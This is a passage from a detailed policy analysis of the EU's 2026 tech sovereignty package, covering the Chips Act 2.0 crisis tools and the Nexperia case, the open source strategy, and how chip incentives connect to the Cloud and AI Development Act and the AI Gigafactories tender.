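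Nexperia would also count as domestic under the test if American or Japanese investors bought a majority stake from Wingtech, without changing where it makes or packages its chips.

The test does almost nothing to reduce Europe's dependence on the United States and East Asia. A bidder could offer servers with American processors, South Korean memory and Nvidia accelerators that TSMC makes in Taiwan, and declare all its chip suppliers domestic. American export controls or a war over Taiwan would cut off these chips as easily as before.

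The Commission defends its definition on the grounds that the EU has promised companies from these countries access to its public contracts, and that its partners share an interest in secure supply chains. This argument is strong for public purchasing, because the EU can't treat American bidders worse in contracts that the procurement agreement covers, and European companies want the same access in return. The argument is weaker for technology initiatives and strategic projects, where the same definition decides who may take part. The agreement doesn't regulate industrial subsidies, so the Commission could have chosen a stricter test there, but it probably didn't because Europe needs TSMC, Intel or Samsung if it wants a leading-edge fab soon.

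### The supply chain platform

European Parliament Research notes that the Commission's impact assessment lists the authorities' poor information about supply chains as another of the five causes. The main remedy would be a Business-to-Business Semiconductor Supply Chain Platform. The Commission describes it as a "digital twin" of the supply chain, meaning a computer model that companies keep up to date with their own data. An operator could use it to simulate, for example, the effects of a two-month closure of a packaging plant in Malaysia.

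Each company would see its own data and anonymous, aggregated reports on other companies' data. The platform would issue early warnings, and its legal representative would have to tell the Commission about current or expected disruptions. Companies could choose whether to join, except for production plants with a special status. The EU would pay to set up the platform, which should then finance itself.

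The model's accuracy depends on the data companies provide. Companies know their direct suppliers but often not their suppliers' suppliers, and they are reluctant to reveal either. As an incentive, companies that take an active part would not have to answer the Commission's information requests individually during an alert. That may attract some companies, but a few large gaps in the data could still make a stress test misleading. The annexes list the share of the value chain that the platform covers as an indicator, but set no target for it.

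Article 34 allows only domestic companies to join, which would exclude Nexperia as long as it counts as Chinese-owned. The rule protects confidential data, but it also keeps out the suppliers whose failure the Commission has most reason to worry about. The model would have to estimate their situation from what their customers report.

### Alerts and information requests

Outside a crisis, the Commission and the member states would continue to watch for warning signs such as longer delivery times, sudden price rises and new export restrictions. A national authority that learned of a risk of serious disruption would have to alert the Commission without delay. The Commission would then call an extraordinary meeting of the European Semiconductor Board, seek talks with the countries concerned and ask national authorities how well prepared their key companies are. The member states could agree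 to buy chips together as a precaution.

The Commission's explanatory memorandum contradicts itself on when the Commission could request information from companies. In one passage, the Commission states that it could do so during an alert, but in another, on fundamental rights, it assures companies that it could do so only in a declared crisis. The articles allow requests during an alert. Article 38 lets the Commission send them "to assess the risk of serious disruption", and companies "shall supply" the information. Article 51 sets fines for false, incomplete or late answers. *When Chips Run Short* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, also treats the requests as mandatory during an alert.

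The passage on fundamental rights was probably left over from the 2023 Chips Act, under which companies had to answer only in a crisis. Because the Commission uses this supposed limit to justify the burden on companies, Parliament and the Council should either add it to Article 38 or ask for a new justification.

| | Normal times | Alert | Declared crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive a request | Companies and industry associations | The platform, or companies outside it that sell in the EU | Any company in the chip supply chain |
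| Duty to answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | None | EUR 300,000 | EUR 300,000 |

The limit is EUR 50,000 for small and medium-sized companies. The Commission could fine companies of any size only for intentional or grossly negligent breaches. The amounts are small for a large chipmaker. Infineon takes in EUR 300,000 in about ten minutes, so a company that wants to withhold important information might prefer to pay the fine.

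### Declaring a crisis

The conditions for a crisis would stay the same as in the 2023 Chips Act. Serious disruptions must cause significant shortages, and these must prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products to the extent that critical sectors suffer serious harm. The list of critical sectors includes energy, transport, health, food, digital infrastructure, public administration and defence, but not car making.

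The Commission would need "concrete and reliable evidence" before it could propose that the Council declare a crisis, which the Council would decide by qualified majority. The crisis stage could last up to 12 months, and the Council could extend it. Freshfields notes that the law does not define terms such as "significant shortages", but considers the evidence requirement a meaningful safeguard. The firm's example of a case that could meet both conditions is the loss of the dominant maker of leading-edge chips.

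Priority-rated orders are the strongest crisis tool. The Commission could require a manufacturer to fill a particular order before others. This power would cover technology initiatives, strategic projects and companies that had accepted the duty in return for public money. The order would have to benefit a critical sector or one of its suppliers, and the beneficiary would have to show that its own precautions had failed. The Commission would hear the manufacturer before deciding. It could not impose an order that the plant was unable to fill or that would endanger the business. The price would have to be fair, and the manufacturer would not be liable to customers whose orders were delayed as a result.

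A manufacturer that refused the order would face penalties of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day. In a severe shortage, this might be too little to make it comply. If the order took up 10% of a plant's output, at a price 30% below what other customers were offering, filling it would cost 3% of turnover, twice the maximum penalty. A "fair" price based on the average of recent years, which the preamble suggests, could easily be that far below the market price.

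The United States can also order companies to serve its needs first. If such an order reached a chip company in the EU during a crisis and threatened critical sectors, the Commission could respond with its own priority-rated order, even if the company had never applied for a special status. The company would then face competing demands from the US and the EU for the same chips.

Common purchasing would require at least two member states to ask the Commission to buy on behalf of all that wish to take part. The Commission could also finance production in return for first claim on the output. Freshfields compares this with the joint purchase of vaccines during the pandemic. Common purchasing would stop governments from outbidding one another, but it would not produce more chips in the short term, and it would cover only public purchases for critical sectors.

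The Commission plans to publish a crisis blueprint by the second quarter of 2027, setting out who does what before and during a crisis. It will draw on a simulation the Commission ran with member states in 2025. A blueprint could shorten the initial confusion in a crisis, but it can't replace the detailed legal rules for priority-rated orders, which the 2023 Chips Act still lacked when the Commission evaluated it. The new draft again sets no deadline for those rules.

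### The Nexperia case under the new rules

In October 2025, the Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia led China to block the company's exports. Had the new law been in force, it would have helped most in finding out what was happening. The platform might have shown in advance how many carmakers depended on Nexperia, but it might not have shown how much depended on one packaging plant in Dongguan, since Nexperia itself could not have joined. Once the alert had gone out, the Commission could have sent Nexperia and its competitors mandatory questions about stocks and capacity instead of setting up a special task force, though it would have had little power to make the Chinese plants answer.

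The crisis tools would probably have stayed unused. The shortage hit carmakers, which are not a critical sector, and the worst of it was over in about a month. Even in a declared crisis, a priority-rated order could not have applied to the plants in China. Nexperia's European fabs had no special status, and their problem was packaging. Competitors with that status could have received orders only for critical sectors and their suppliers, and carmakers would still have had to test and approve any replacement part. A decision in Beijing ended the export block, and European governments did not need a Chips Act to negotiate with China.

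Compulsory stocks under Article 32 would have made the largest difference. Suppose a car contains 500 simple parts of the kind that Nexperia makes, at two cents each. A three-month reserve for all the cars built in the EU would then cost about EUR 30 million, compared with the Commission's rough estimate of EUR 5 billion in lost output. The true cost would be higher, because the reserve would have to include the right versions of many different parts, and suppliers several steps away from the carmaker use most of them. Even so, the reserve would probably cost far less than the lost output. Carmakers need a law to build up these stocks because each company has to pay for its own reserve without knowing whether it will need it.

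The Chips Act 2.0 would also give the EU no new power to intervene in the control of a company such as Nexperia.

### Objections from industry and trade law

Before the proposal was published, Orgalim, the association of technology industries, argued that the EU should not impose mandatory reporting on supply chains. The Commission partly followed this advice, since most companies could stay out of the platform and would have to answer questions only in an alert or a crisis. The Commission estimates that a large company would need up to ten working days per request, at a cost of about EUR 2,783. That is less than EUR 280 a day, which seems low for staff who know a chip company's suppliers well enough to answer. The estimate also leaves out the main worry, that confidential information might leak. The Commission offers professional secrecy and aggregated reports as safeguards, but no compensation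 if they fail.

Chipmakers can object that priority-rated orders may drive away customers who have to wait. The Commission answers that nearly all the plants concerned would have accepted the duty to take such orders in advance, in return for a subsidy or faster permits. This is fair, but the protection from liability may not hold if a customer in Asia or the United States sues at home, under a contract governed by foreign law. Freshfields advises manufacturers to prepare for priority-rated orders in their contracts, for instance through force majeure clauses.

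Chip users outside the critical sectors have more reason to complain. In a crisis, a carmaker's order could be delayed so that a hospital supplier's is filled first, and the carmaker could not claim damages. Few people would object to that priority. But carmakers' losses did much to bring about the law, and it would mainly give them better information and might require them to hold stocks.

Orgalim also opposes general local content requirements, and the draft is open to a legal challenge on this point. Its broad definition of "domestic" avoids discrimination between a German and an American supplier, but doesn't settle whether buyers may favour chips based on where they are made. The WTO procurement agreement prohibits "offsets", which are conditions that encourage local development, such as the use of domestic content. A public buyer that gave a bid extra points for using chips from a first-of-a-kind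 plant in the EU might be imposing an offset. Article 30 requires buyers to respect the EU's international commitments, but leaves a hospital or a water company to work out whether the criterion is legal. The Commission's planned guidance for public buyers would need to make this clear.

China has no rights under the procurement agreement, but it could challenge the measures that apply to private companies. If the Commission ordered carmakers to use at least one domestic supplier, Taiwanese and American chip companies would qualify but Chinese ones would not. WTO rules on trade in goods generally forbid favouring one member's products over another's. The EU could invoke the exception for essential security interests, which is easier to defend for power grids and defence equipment than for car electronics.

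## June 2026: the open source strategy

The open source strategy lists what the Commission intends to do, mostly with EU research and digital funds, and has no legal force. The CADA contains a few related duties, which would become binding if Parliament and the Council passed it.

The European Commission argues in the Communication that Europe writes a lot of open source code but struggles to build lasting products on it. Funding tends to stop after a project's early stage, nobody guarantees maintenance, and public tenders favour established vendors. Nearly half of Europe's code contributions come from companies with fewer than 50 employees, which find it hard to grow. The Commission writes that the EU spends EUR 264 billion a year "mostly on US proprietary IT products and services".

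### What the EUR 264 billion measures

The figure comes from a study by Asterès, a French economics consultancy, for Cigref, an association of large French IT users. *La dépendance technologique au cloud-logiciel américain* (Bersinger, 2025) estimated the economic effects of European purchases of American cloud and software services. According to the chair of a French parliamentary inquiry, who summarised the result in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026), American suppliers receive 83% of what European companies spend on cloud services and software, or about EUR 265 billion a year. This implies total spending of about EUR 320 billion.

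The figure covers purchases by companies, so it does not measure public budgets. It also depends on the supplier's nationality, not the software's licence. Because Red Hat is American, the figure would include a subscription to its version of Linux, even though the software is open source, but it would exclude closed software from SAP, which is German.

Open source could replace only part of this spending. A cloud bill also covers servers, electricity and technicians, and a company that moved to an open source database on Amazon's servers would still be paying Amazon. The EUR 264 billion is therefore a rough measure of Europe's dependence on American suppliers, but it overstates how much business European open source companies could win.

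Price increases support the Commission's case more strongly than the total does. CIO Platform's *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026) describes a second Asterès study for Cigref, in which 54 chief information officers reported that their costs had risen by 8.7% a year over three years, or about 28% in all. Some saw increases of up to 51% when they renewed a contract. The sample is small, and Cigref's members have a reason to complain about their suppliers. But suppliers would find it hard to raise prices that much if customers could easily leave.

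### A shared catalogue and 30 million users

The Commission wants to expand the Open Internet Stack, which follows on from the Next Generation Internet grants, into a shared catalogue of European open source components and finished programs. It has set aside EUR 41.3 million for three calls for proposals in 2026 and 2027. Existing business support networks would help publicise the software.

The EU's existing catalogue for public administrations listed 1,047 solutions in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026), so a shortage of lists is probably not what holds these buyers back. A catalogue saves them time, but a ministry choosing an email system also has to know who will install it and whether that company will still exist in ten years.

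The strategy's main numerical target is for open source collaboration and office tools, instant messaging and secure email to have at least 30 million active users by 2030, or about one in 15 people in the EU. The Commission plans to pursue this target with the member states, in particular through the Digital Commons consortium.

How hard the target is to meet depends on who counts as a user, but the Commission does not define this or give a starting figure. LibreOffice, an open source office suite whose foundation is based in Berlin, has an estimated 200 million users worldwide. If 15% of them live in the EU, the EU has already reached the target. But many people who have LibreOffice installed mostly use Microsoft Office, and counting them would not measure dependence. A target for the number of public employees who use open source as their main office software would be more useful, though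 much harder to meet.

Digital identity may bring open source to more people than the catalogue will. The European Digital Identity Wallet is an app for proving one's identity online, and EU law already requires its application software to be open source, with narrow exceptions. The Commission promises a software kit to help companies connect their systems to the wallet, and an open source reference version of a similar wallet for businesses. It is also considering a consortium for digital education, which might develop an open source software suite for schools and universities.

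### Maintenance, forks and mirrors

Earlier EU grants mostly paid for new software and left maintenance to volunteers or employers. The Commission now plans to identify the most important components, pay for their upkeep and prepare for losing access to them.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would help draw up a list of the most exposed open source dependencies. Much of the information could come from the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to keep an inventory of the software components in their products. Authorities can request these inventories and see whether the same small component appears in thousands of products, in which case a flaw in it would spread widely. But most of the manufacturers' duties apply only from December 2027, so an earlier list would need other sources.

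The new Open Source Maintenance Instrument would help maintain and secure essential components. The Commission describes it in a single bullet point and gives no budget or selection rules. Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* (2026) reports that the Digital Commons consortium is already testing the approach with Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays developers to maintain widely used open source software. This model is sensible because maintainers can be paid for security fixes and testing without having to present that work as innovation.

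The instrument is also meant to give Europe the capacity to fork projects. Open source licences already permit this, but a fork also needs developers who know the code, servers to build and distribute it, and users who switch to the new version. OpenTofu succeeded because companies with a commercial interest in it supplied developers. A European fork of Linux would be far harder to sustain. By the Commission's figures, the German companies SUSE and Linutronix made 3.8% and 2.0% of the changes in version 6.15 of the kernel, the core of Linux. Many Europeans also contribute as employees of American companies, which might not let them work on a fork.

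Mirroring addresses a simpler problem, the loss of access to code. Developers store much of the world's open source code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and their tools automatically download components from a handful of online collections. In 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions. The Commission wants to support European copies of the most critical code and packages, along with the systems that turn source code into working programs. This protection is cheap compared with a fork. However, a mirror starts to go out of date the day access ends, so a long interruption would still require people who can repair the code.

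The Commission also plans voluntary security attestations, which would give buyers some evidence that a project follows good practice. Volunteers may not have time to apply for them, so the scheme will probably work best for projects backed by a foundation or company.

### European stewards and a foundation for public infrastructure

Foundations look after most of the important open source components, but the European Commission notes that large American and Chinese technology companies provide "a massive share" of the money and contributions. It wants to help set up more stewards in Europe by providing financial support in priority areas and a toolkit on legal and business questions. It will also study whether European foundations could operate under a single set of rules across the EU. Open Future points out that Mastodon, an open source social network, lost its non-profit status in Germany,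 an example of how badly national rules can fit such projects.

A steward's location affects which laws it has to follow. In October 2024 the maintainers of the Linux kernel removed several Russian developers from their official list, citing legal requirements related to sanctions. European stewards would be subject primarily to European law, but they would still depend on American companies if those companies employed most of the developers.

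The Commission plans a European Digital Public Infrastructure Foundation for EU-funded software. The foundation would become the long-term steward of the reference versions of the identity and business wallets. The annexes add a section for AI. A permanent owner would be useful because research consortia usually dissolve when their grants end. Open Future welcomes the idea and doubts that the Digital Commons consortium could do the job, because such consortia are slow to set up and designed for cooperation between governments.

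### Operating systems and chip designs

The Commission also names technologies that "could be further developed" with EU money, including cloud software, tools for programmers, AI models, chip designs, and operating systems for computers, phones, robots and drones. It has not committed to delivering any particular product.

A European phone system would need access to apps as well as good software. The core of Android is already open source, but most phones come with Google's app store and other closed services, and some banking apps do not run without them. In *EU Tech Sovereignty*, the campaign group Free Software Foundation Europe welcomes the plan but also calls for effective enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on the largest platforms.

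For chips, the Commission proposes open source design tools and open processor designs, such as those based on RISC-V. Designers have already used open tools to make working chips on older nodes. The newest nodes are harder because foundries disclose process details only under confidentiality agreements, so volunteers can't simply write software for them. In the next few years, open tools are therefore most likely to help students, researchers and makers of simple chips.

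The plans for industry may be more realistic. Carmakers already develop shared software through the Eclipse Foundation for functions on which they don't compete, and railway companies do something similar. The Commission wants to support more such projects. Participants have a reason to keep paying for maintenance because they use the code in their own products.

### Open source software and open-weight AI

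A footnote in the Communication defines open source as software under a licence that meets the Open Source Initiative's definition, the usual standard. On the next page, the Commission includes the French company Mistral among its examples of successful open source companies and praises it for its "open-weight" language models, although open-weight is not the same as open source.

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training. With the weights, a ministry can run the model on its own computers, adapt it, and keep using it if the developer raises its prices or goes out of business. But the weights do not show what data the developer trained the model on, and they are not enough to rebuild it. Some open-weight licences also restrict commercial use, which open source licences are not allowed to do.

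The Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. It does not always require the data itself. OpenEuroLLM, a project to which the EU contributes EUR 20 million, aims to publish its training data as well.

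Open weights provide most of the protection needed by a ministry that only wants to avoid being cut off, but they are less useful to a developer who wants to check the model for bias or a government that wants Europe to be able to build the next one. The strategy does not define "open model", although two of its indicators use the term, so a project that published only its weights could probably count as a success.

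Open Future argues that the approach is too narrow for AI because European developers also need data. It wants clearer copyright rules for AI training and a shared European pool of data in the public interest. This is a fair objection to the strategy's scope, though the Commission set out its main plans for data separately, in the Data Union Strategy.

### What changes for public administrations

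The Commission says the principle "public money, public code" will guide its own choices. The Free Software Foundation Europe launched a campaign under that name in 2017, demanding that software developed with public money be available for everyone to use and change. The Commission allows exceptions for security, confidentiality and legal constraints.

The Commission will write purchasing guidelines for other public bodies. Tenders often describe the features of an existing closed product, combine many services in one contract, or require a turnover that small companies don't have. Many also compare only the immediate price and leave out the later cost of switching. The guidelines would explain how to ask for open standards, evaluate open source bids and pay for maintenance. They could also help purchasing officers, who take a personal risk when they choose an unfamiliar product, by making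 that choice easier to defend.

The Commission has also started to use more open source itself. It has launched a messaging platform based on Matrix, an open protocol that lets organisations run their own servers and still communicate with one another. It has a collaboration environment based on openDesk, a German package that combines existing open source programs for documents, files, email and meetings. It plans to have staff test laptops with "alternative operating systems", presumably versions of Linux.

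These trials are worth watching because the Commission has the same problems as a national ministry, including confidential files and staff used to Microsoft's programs. The Communication does not say how many employees will take part or whether the new tools will replace the old ones. If staff use both, the Commission will pay for two systems and still depend on Microsoft.

### What the CADA would make binding

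The Commission put its open source rules for public bodies in the CADA. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) has a chapter on open source, Articles 41 to 44, and a related duty in Article 7:

| Article | Who has a duty | What they must do | What stays voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Member states | Adopt a cloud and AI strategy that includes support for cloud technology built on open hardware and software | How much support to give |
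| 41 | The EU and member states | Encourage public bodies to use open source components and open standards for cloud and AI | Whether a public body uses them |
| 42 | Public bodies that release their own software as open source | Publish it through a catalogue connected to the EU's | Whether to release it |
| 43 | The Commission | Maintain the EU catalogue and keep it free of charge | Whether other catalogues connect to it |
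| 44 | The Commission | Run a network of public open source offices, with at least two meetings a year | Whether an office joins |

No public body would have to buy open source software or publish the software it pays for. Article 41, whose title contains the words "open source first", only requires governments to encourage the use of open source, and lets buyers consider functions, security, total cost and "other relevant, duly justified objective criteria". The chapter has no fines. The Commission could in theory take a government to court for not encouraging open source, but it would be hard to prove how much encouragement is enough.

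An earlier version was evidently stricter. The preamble still refers to an obligation "to conduct an open-source assessment" and another to make software available for reuse, but neither appears in the articles. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had asked who would compare open source programs with closed ones, so the Commission may have dropped the assessment for practical reasons. Parliament and the Council will have to either delete the reference or restore the duty.

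CNLL's *European open source strategy* (2026), a statement by the association of French open source companies, says the Commission weakened both principles between a late May draft and the final text. CNLL also notes that a 2016 French law uses the same verb, "encourage". It argues that almost ten years later, French authorities still sign large contracts with foreign vendors, and that the national health data platform went to Microsoft's cloud. CNLL's members would profit from a stronger rule, but the French experience is the best available evidence of what such a clause achieves.

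As drafted, Article 41 would have little effect by itself. Vendors of closed software would lose nothing on the day the law took effect, though the article could influence tenders if governments followed it with instructions to their own agencies. The law firm Jones Day reads it differently in *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026), calling it "a structural procurement preference" and warning software vendors to take it seriously. In *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, SUSE asks whether the rule amounts to "words, or action". SUSE sells open source software, so it too has a commercial interest in the answer.

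The requirement that the identity wallet be open source is much stronger, and it was already law before the package.

### What open source groups want changed

OpenForum Europe, a think tank that has campaigned for open source for over 20 years, called the package "a landmark moment". Gates, Givropoulou and Karhu (2026), in *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source*, praise the plans for maintenance and stewards but want more money for them. Their organisation had earlier made a conservative estimate that a European maintenance fund would need EUR 350 million. That is more than a sixth of the EUR 2 billion the Commission expects the whole strategy to cost. They also observe that most of the planned training teaches people to use open source, while the shortage is of people who can maintain it and run its projects.

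The Free Software Foundation Europe criticises the strategy for lacking concrete goals, milestones and secure funding. It wants the reform of the EU's general procurement rules to make "public money, public code" mandatory, a requirement that would cover far more than cloud and AI. In its statement, the foundation makes the package look more powerful than it is. It wrongly describes the EUR 264 billion as public IT spending, and wrongly claims that the CADA would require administrations to make the software they buy available for reuse.

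Open Future objects that the Commission left out shared resources other than code, such as Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap and scientific datasets. The Commission had consulted on "open digital ecosystems", but the final plan has a narrower title and scope. Open Future warns that supporting only European software companies could replace "one set of corporate dependencies with another".

The groups disagree about how public purchasing should change. CNLL wants a legal duty to buy open source, with a documented reason for every exception. Open Future found that public bodies lacked political will, clear guidance and shared expertise, and that existing rules were not the main obstacle. The French example fits both views, because the law was weak and, according to CNLL, the government dismantled its central open source team in early 2024. Without such a team, public bodies would probably make many exceptions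 even under a mandatory rule, and document them as required.

Open Future and CNLL also differ on who should control the software. Open Future favours community governance. CNLL fears that a requirement for "open governance" in tenders would exclude most European open source companies and favour foundations with American and Chinese funding. A buyer concerned about sovereignty might do better to ask whether another company could take over the work if the current supplier failed. This can be possible even with software from a single company, if enough outsiders know the code.

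### Doubts about sovereignty and security

Benito Bethencourt (2026), in *Evaluating the EU Open Source Strategy*, sees strengths in the plan but argues that the Commission's definition of sovereignty, which concerns Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" technology, does not fit open source. Open source involves giving up much of that control. An American cloud company can take code that European taxpayers paid for and sell it as a service, and because of its size it may earn more from the code than the developers do.

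European ownership can also be temporary. The Commission lists the Italian electronics maker Arduino among its European success stories, but the American chip company Qualcomm had announced in October 2025 that it would buy Arduino. Under an open licence, customers keep the right to use and change the designs they already have, so the sale harms them less than the sale of a closed supplier would. Open licences therefore offer a modest kind of sovereignty, which protects users from being cut off or overcharged but does not guarantee that Europe will have an industry of its own.

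Security is the other main objection. Attackers can read public code too, and AI has made searching for flaws much faster. The Commission concedes this and calls for "appropriate mitigation measures". Gates and colleagues reject the idea that open source is a security liability, but they note that the debate intensified in spring 2026 because of Claude Mythos, a powerful AI model from Anthropic.

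The attack on XZ Utils, a small compression tool used in many versions of Linux, supports both sides. Over about two years, an attacker won the trust of its overworked volunteer maintainer and then added a hidden way into other people's computers. A Microsoft engineer discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that logins on his system were slightly slow. He was able to trace the cause in the public code, which would have been harder if the source had been closed. Paying a second maintainer might have prevented the attack.

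AI makes maintenance more valuable for the same reason. Maintainers can use the same tools as attackers to find flaws, but somebody has to check the reports, write the fixes and persuade users to install them. If AI finds flaws faster than a small team can fix them, publishing the code becomes riskier. The maintenance instrument is therefore the most important part of the strategy for open source security.

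### Fourteen indicators, few of them about dependence

The Commission will judge the strategy by 14 indicators, listed in the annexes. They fall roughly into these groups:

| What they measure | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Funding, training and other support | 7 | Share of EU calls that include open source; number of companies supported; share of critical dependencies that receive maintenance money |
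| Institutions, standards and assessments | 4 | Foundation set up; experts taking part in standards work; solutions assessed |
| Use of the software | 2 | Downloads of Open Internet Stack components; reuse in partner countries |
| Readiness of public authorities | 1 | A scoreboard |

Most of these indicators measure the activity of the Commission and its partners. The Commission could train more people, fund more projects and advise more ministries while American suppliers' market share continued to grow. None of the indicators tracks spending on closed software or how many public bodies have replaced it. They also omit the target of 30 million users.

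The best indicator is the share of critical dependencies that receive maintenance support, because it compares support with need. However, the Commission influences both how many dependencies are listed as critical and how many receive support, and a short list would be easier to cover than a complete one. Downloads are less reliable, since automated systems may fetch the same component thousands of times for a single user. The readiness scoreboard could become useful if it recorded whether an authority can move its data and change suppliers within a set time.

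The annexes give no target values. The Commission will discuss progress with the member states every year but report to Parliament only every three years, so Parliament may receive just one report before the 2030 deadline for the user target.

### Progress by December 2026

Parts of the strategy were in place before June, including the Commission's messaging and collaboration platforms, the maintenance pilot and the first calls for the Open Internet Stack. A EUR 6 million support centre for open source mapping and location software is due to open in early 2027.

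The clearest new step is on technical standards. The Commission had promised to use its revision of the EU's Standardisation Regulation to improve cooperation between open source developers and the bodies that write standards. It has since proposed the new regulation, which Adach (2026) welcomed on behalf of OpenForum Europe on 7 October in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. Companies often use official standards to show that they comply with laws such as the Cyber Resilience Act, so developers without a say in a standard may later find that their software does not fit it. Gates and colleagues want the Commission to clarify whether working code should come before a standard or follow it. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on this regulation too.

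On 16 November, supporters met in Brussels for a summit on digital commons. NGI Commons' *Digital Commons Policy Summit 2026* (2026), a report by an EU-funded project, has a headline saying that the EU now "has everything it needs" to put open source at the centre. That was optimistic, because the maintenance instrument, the list of exposed dependencies and the new foundation were apparently still in preparation, and large new spending will have to wait for the EU budget that begins in 2028. The Commission had also asked governments to include the package in the national digital plans they were due to revise in December 2026.

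## How the chip and open source measures connect to the Cloud and AI Development Act

In the Communication, the European Commission calls the parts of the package "interlinked initiatives". It argues this most specifically in its proposal for the Chips Act 2.0. The CADA would bring new data centres to Europe, these would need AI chips, and the Commission expects the extra demand to support European chipmakers. The open source strategy would contribute some of the chip designs, as well as software for the data centres. The energy roadmap has little to do with these links. Both the CADA and the Chips Act 2.0 are still proposals.

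### What the CADA would do

Three foreign companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, and Europe has too few data centres for the AI computing it wants to do. The European Commission aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and to meet demand in full by 2035. These aims appear in the explanatory memorandum to the Cloud and AI Development Act, but the Act's articles set no target and only require the Commission to monitor the gap between capacity and demand.

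Each member state where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone". The authorities would assess the whole zone in advance and issue a baseline permit covering what most data centres need. An operator would need further permits only for features specific to its site, and the authorities would have at most 12 months to decide on them. The baseline permit would not cover the grid connection, which often takes the longest to get in crowded locations such as Frankfurt and Amsterdam. The dates also need correcting, because governments would have to designate the zones within six months of the law's entry into force, but the law would not apply until six months after that.

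For cloud services, the CADA would create four "Union assurance levels". *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), an analysis by the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, expects this to be the most consequential part of the proposal. The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026):

| Level | Main conditions | Providers under foreign control |
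|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider, equipment and customer data are in the EU | Allowed, unless their home country makes them report undisclosed software flaws to its authorities |
| 2 | Staff and technical support are also in the EU | Allowed if they can prevent foreign access to data, foreign-ordered interruptions and the effects of foreign sanctions |
| 3 | Staff are also EU citizens | Excluded, unless the Commission has approved their home country |
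| 4 | No foreign company or government controls the development of the software | Excluded |

Providers would assess themselves for level 1 and pay an independent auditor for the higher levels. A national authority would then recognise the service for the whole EU, though small companies would get automatic recognition at level 1.

Each government would have a year to assess which public activities matter for public order, and whether they need level 2, 3 or 4. The EU institutions would do the same for themselves. All other public bodies would have to use at least level 1. A municipal library would probably need only level 1, while a police database might need level 3 or 4. The Commission could overrule a government that chose an unsuitable level. A public body that had to change provider would have at most 12 months to switch. Buyers could make exceptions if no recognised service met their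 needs, if an earlier tender had attracted no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate.

Public bodies that buy "innovative" cloud services or AI systems would have to give bidders some credit for their contribution to a European cloud and AI industry.

### Three definitions of a European chip

Nothing in the CADA would oblige a data centre to use European chips. The European Commission proposes incentives in three places, and the definition of a European chip varies:

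| Measure | Which chips count | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Research programmes (Article 4) | Designed and manufactured in the EU | Support for developing AI servers |
| Data centre strategic projects (Article 14) | Designed and/or manufactured in the EU | Meets one of five criteria, of which a project needs two |
| Award criteria in tenders (Article 32) | Designed and/or manufactured in the EU, as far as feasible | Extra points for the bidder |

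Under Articles 14 and 32, a processor that a French company designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan would count as European. These incentives would therefore help European chip designers, who could keep using foreign foundries, but would do much less for European fabs.

The criterion for strategic projects is also easy to meet. It covers any chips in "data centre systems", and AI servers need power chips, which Infineon already sells, as well as accelerators. An operator that filled its racks with Nvidia accelerators could argue that its power supplies met the criterion. It could also qualify without meeting the criterion, for example by serving hospitals and using an innovative cooling system. Under Article 14, the chips should contribute to the objectives of the 2023 Chips Act, which the Commission proposed to repeal on the same day.

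The award criteria could make more of a difference. The Commission suggests giving European added value no more than 15 of 120 points, and two of the four criteria mention hardware. If all four count equally, European hardware could earn a bidder up to 7.5 points. Suppose price is worth 60 points, and a bidder who charges twice the lowest price gets half of them. A bidder with European chips could then charge about 14% more than a rival without them and still tie. That is a considerable advantage from a criterion that the draft calls "ancillary and not decisive". It is also stronger than anything in the Chips Act 2.0, where the security of supply declaration is voluntary at first.

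Several things limit the rule's effect. The CADA does not define "innovative", so a buyer could decide that an ordinary cloud contract falls outside the rule. If European hardware is not feasible, components from a third country can also earn points for improving security of supply. American accelerators may therefore get the same credit until Europe has a competing product. A cloud provider that equips its data centres for thousands of customers is also unlikely to change its accelerators for a few points in one tender.

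Article 32, which rewards a contribution to "the development of a European cloud and AI ecosystem", may also conflict with the WTO ban on purchasing conditions that encourage local development.

### Where the AI Gigafactory tender stands

The AI Gigafactories would be the most obvious customers for European AI chips, but they are not part of the CADA. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and European countries buy supercomputers, runs the tender for them under a separate 2026 Council regulation, so they can go ahead even if Parliament and the Council never pass the CADA.

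The plans for AI gigafactories have expanded and been delayed. In July 2025 the Commission expected three to five sites with 100,000 AI chips each, and 76 groups had expressed interest, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025). EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* at one point listed the call for tenders for "February 2026 or later". The call opened on 30 July 2026, with up to EUR 10 billion in EU and national funding for up to seven sites, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. The organisers hope private investors will add at least EUR 20 billion.

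Public authorities would not own the sites. They would buy computing time in advance, which gives the operators a reliable first customer and makes it easier for them to borrow. Verdict's *EU to fund seven AI gigafactories* gives the EU's maximum contribution to each project:

| | Projects | First phase, EUR million each | Second phase, EUR million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot 1 | Up to 4 | 100 | 400 |
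| Lot 2 | Up to 3 | 200 | 800 |

If the amounts for the two phases are cumulative, the EU would pay at most EUR 5 billion, and national governments would presumably contribute the same amount. Only EUR 1 billion of the EU's share is for the first phase. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), most of the public money is to come from the EU budget that starts in 2028, which the governments and Parliament have yet to agree on.

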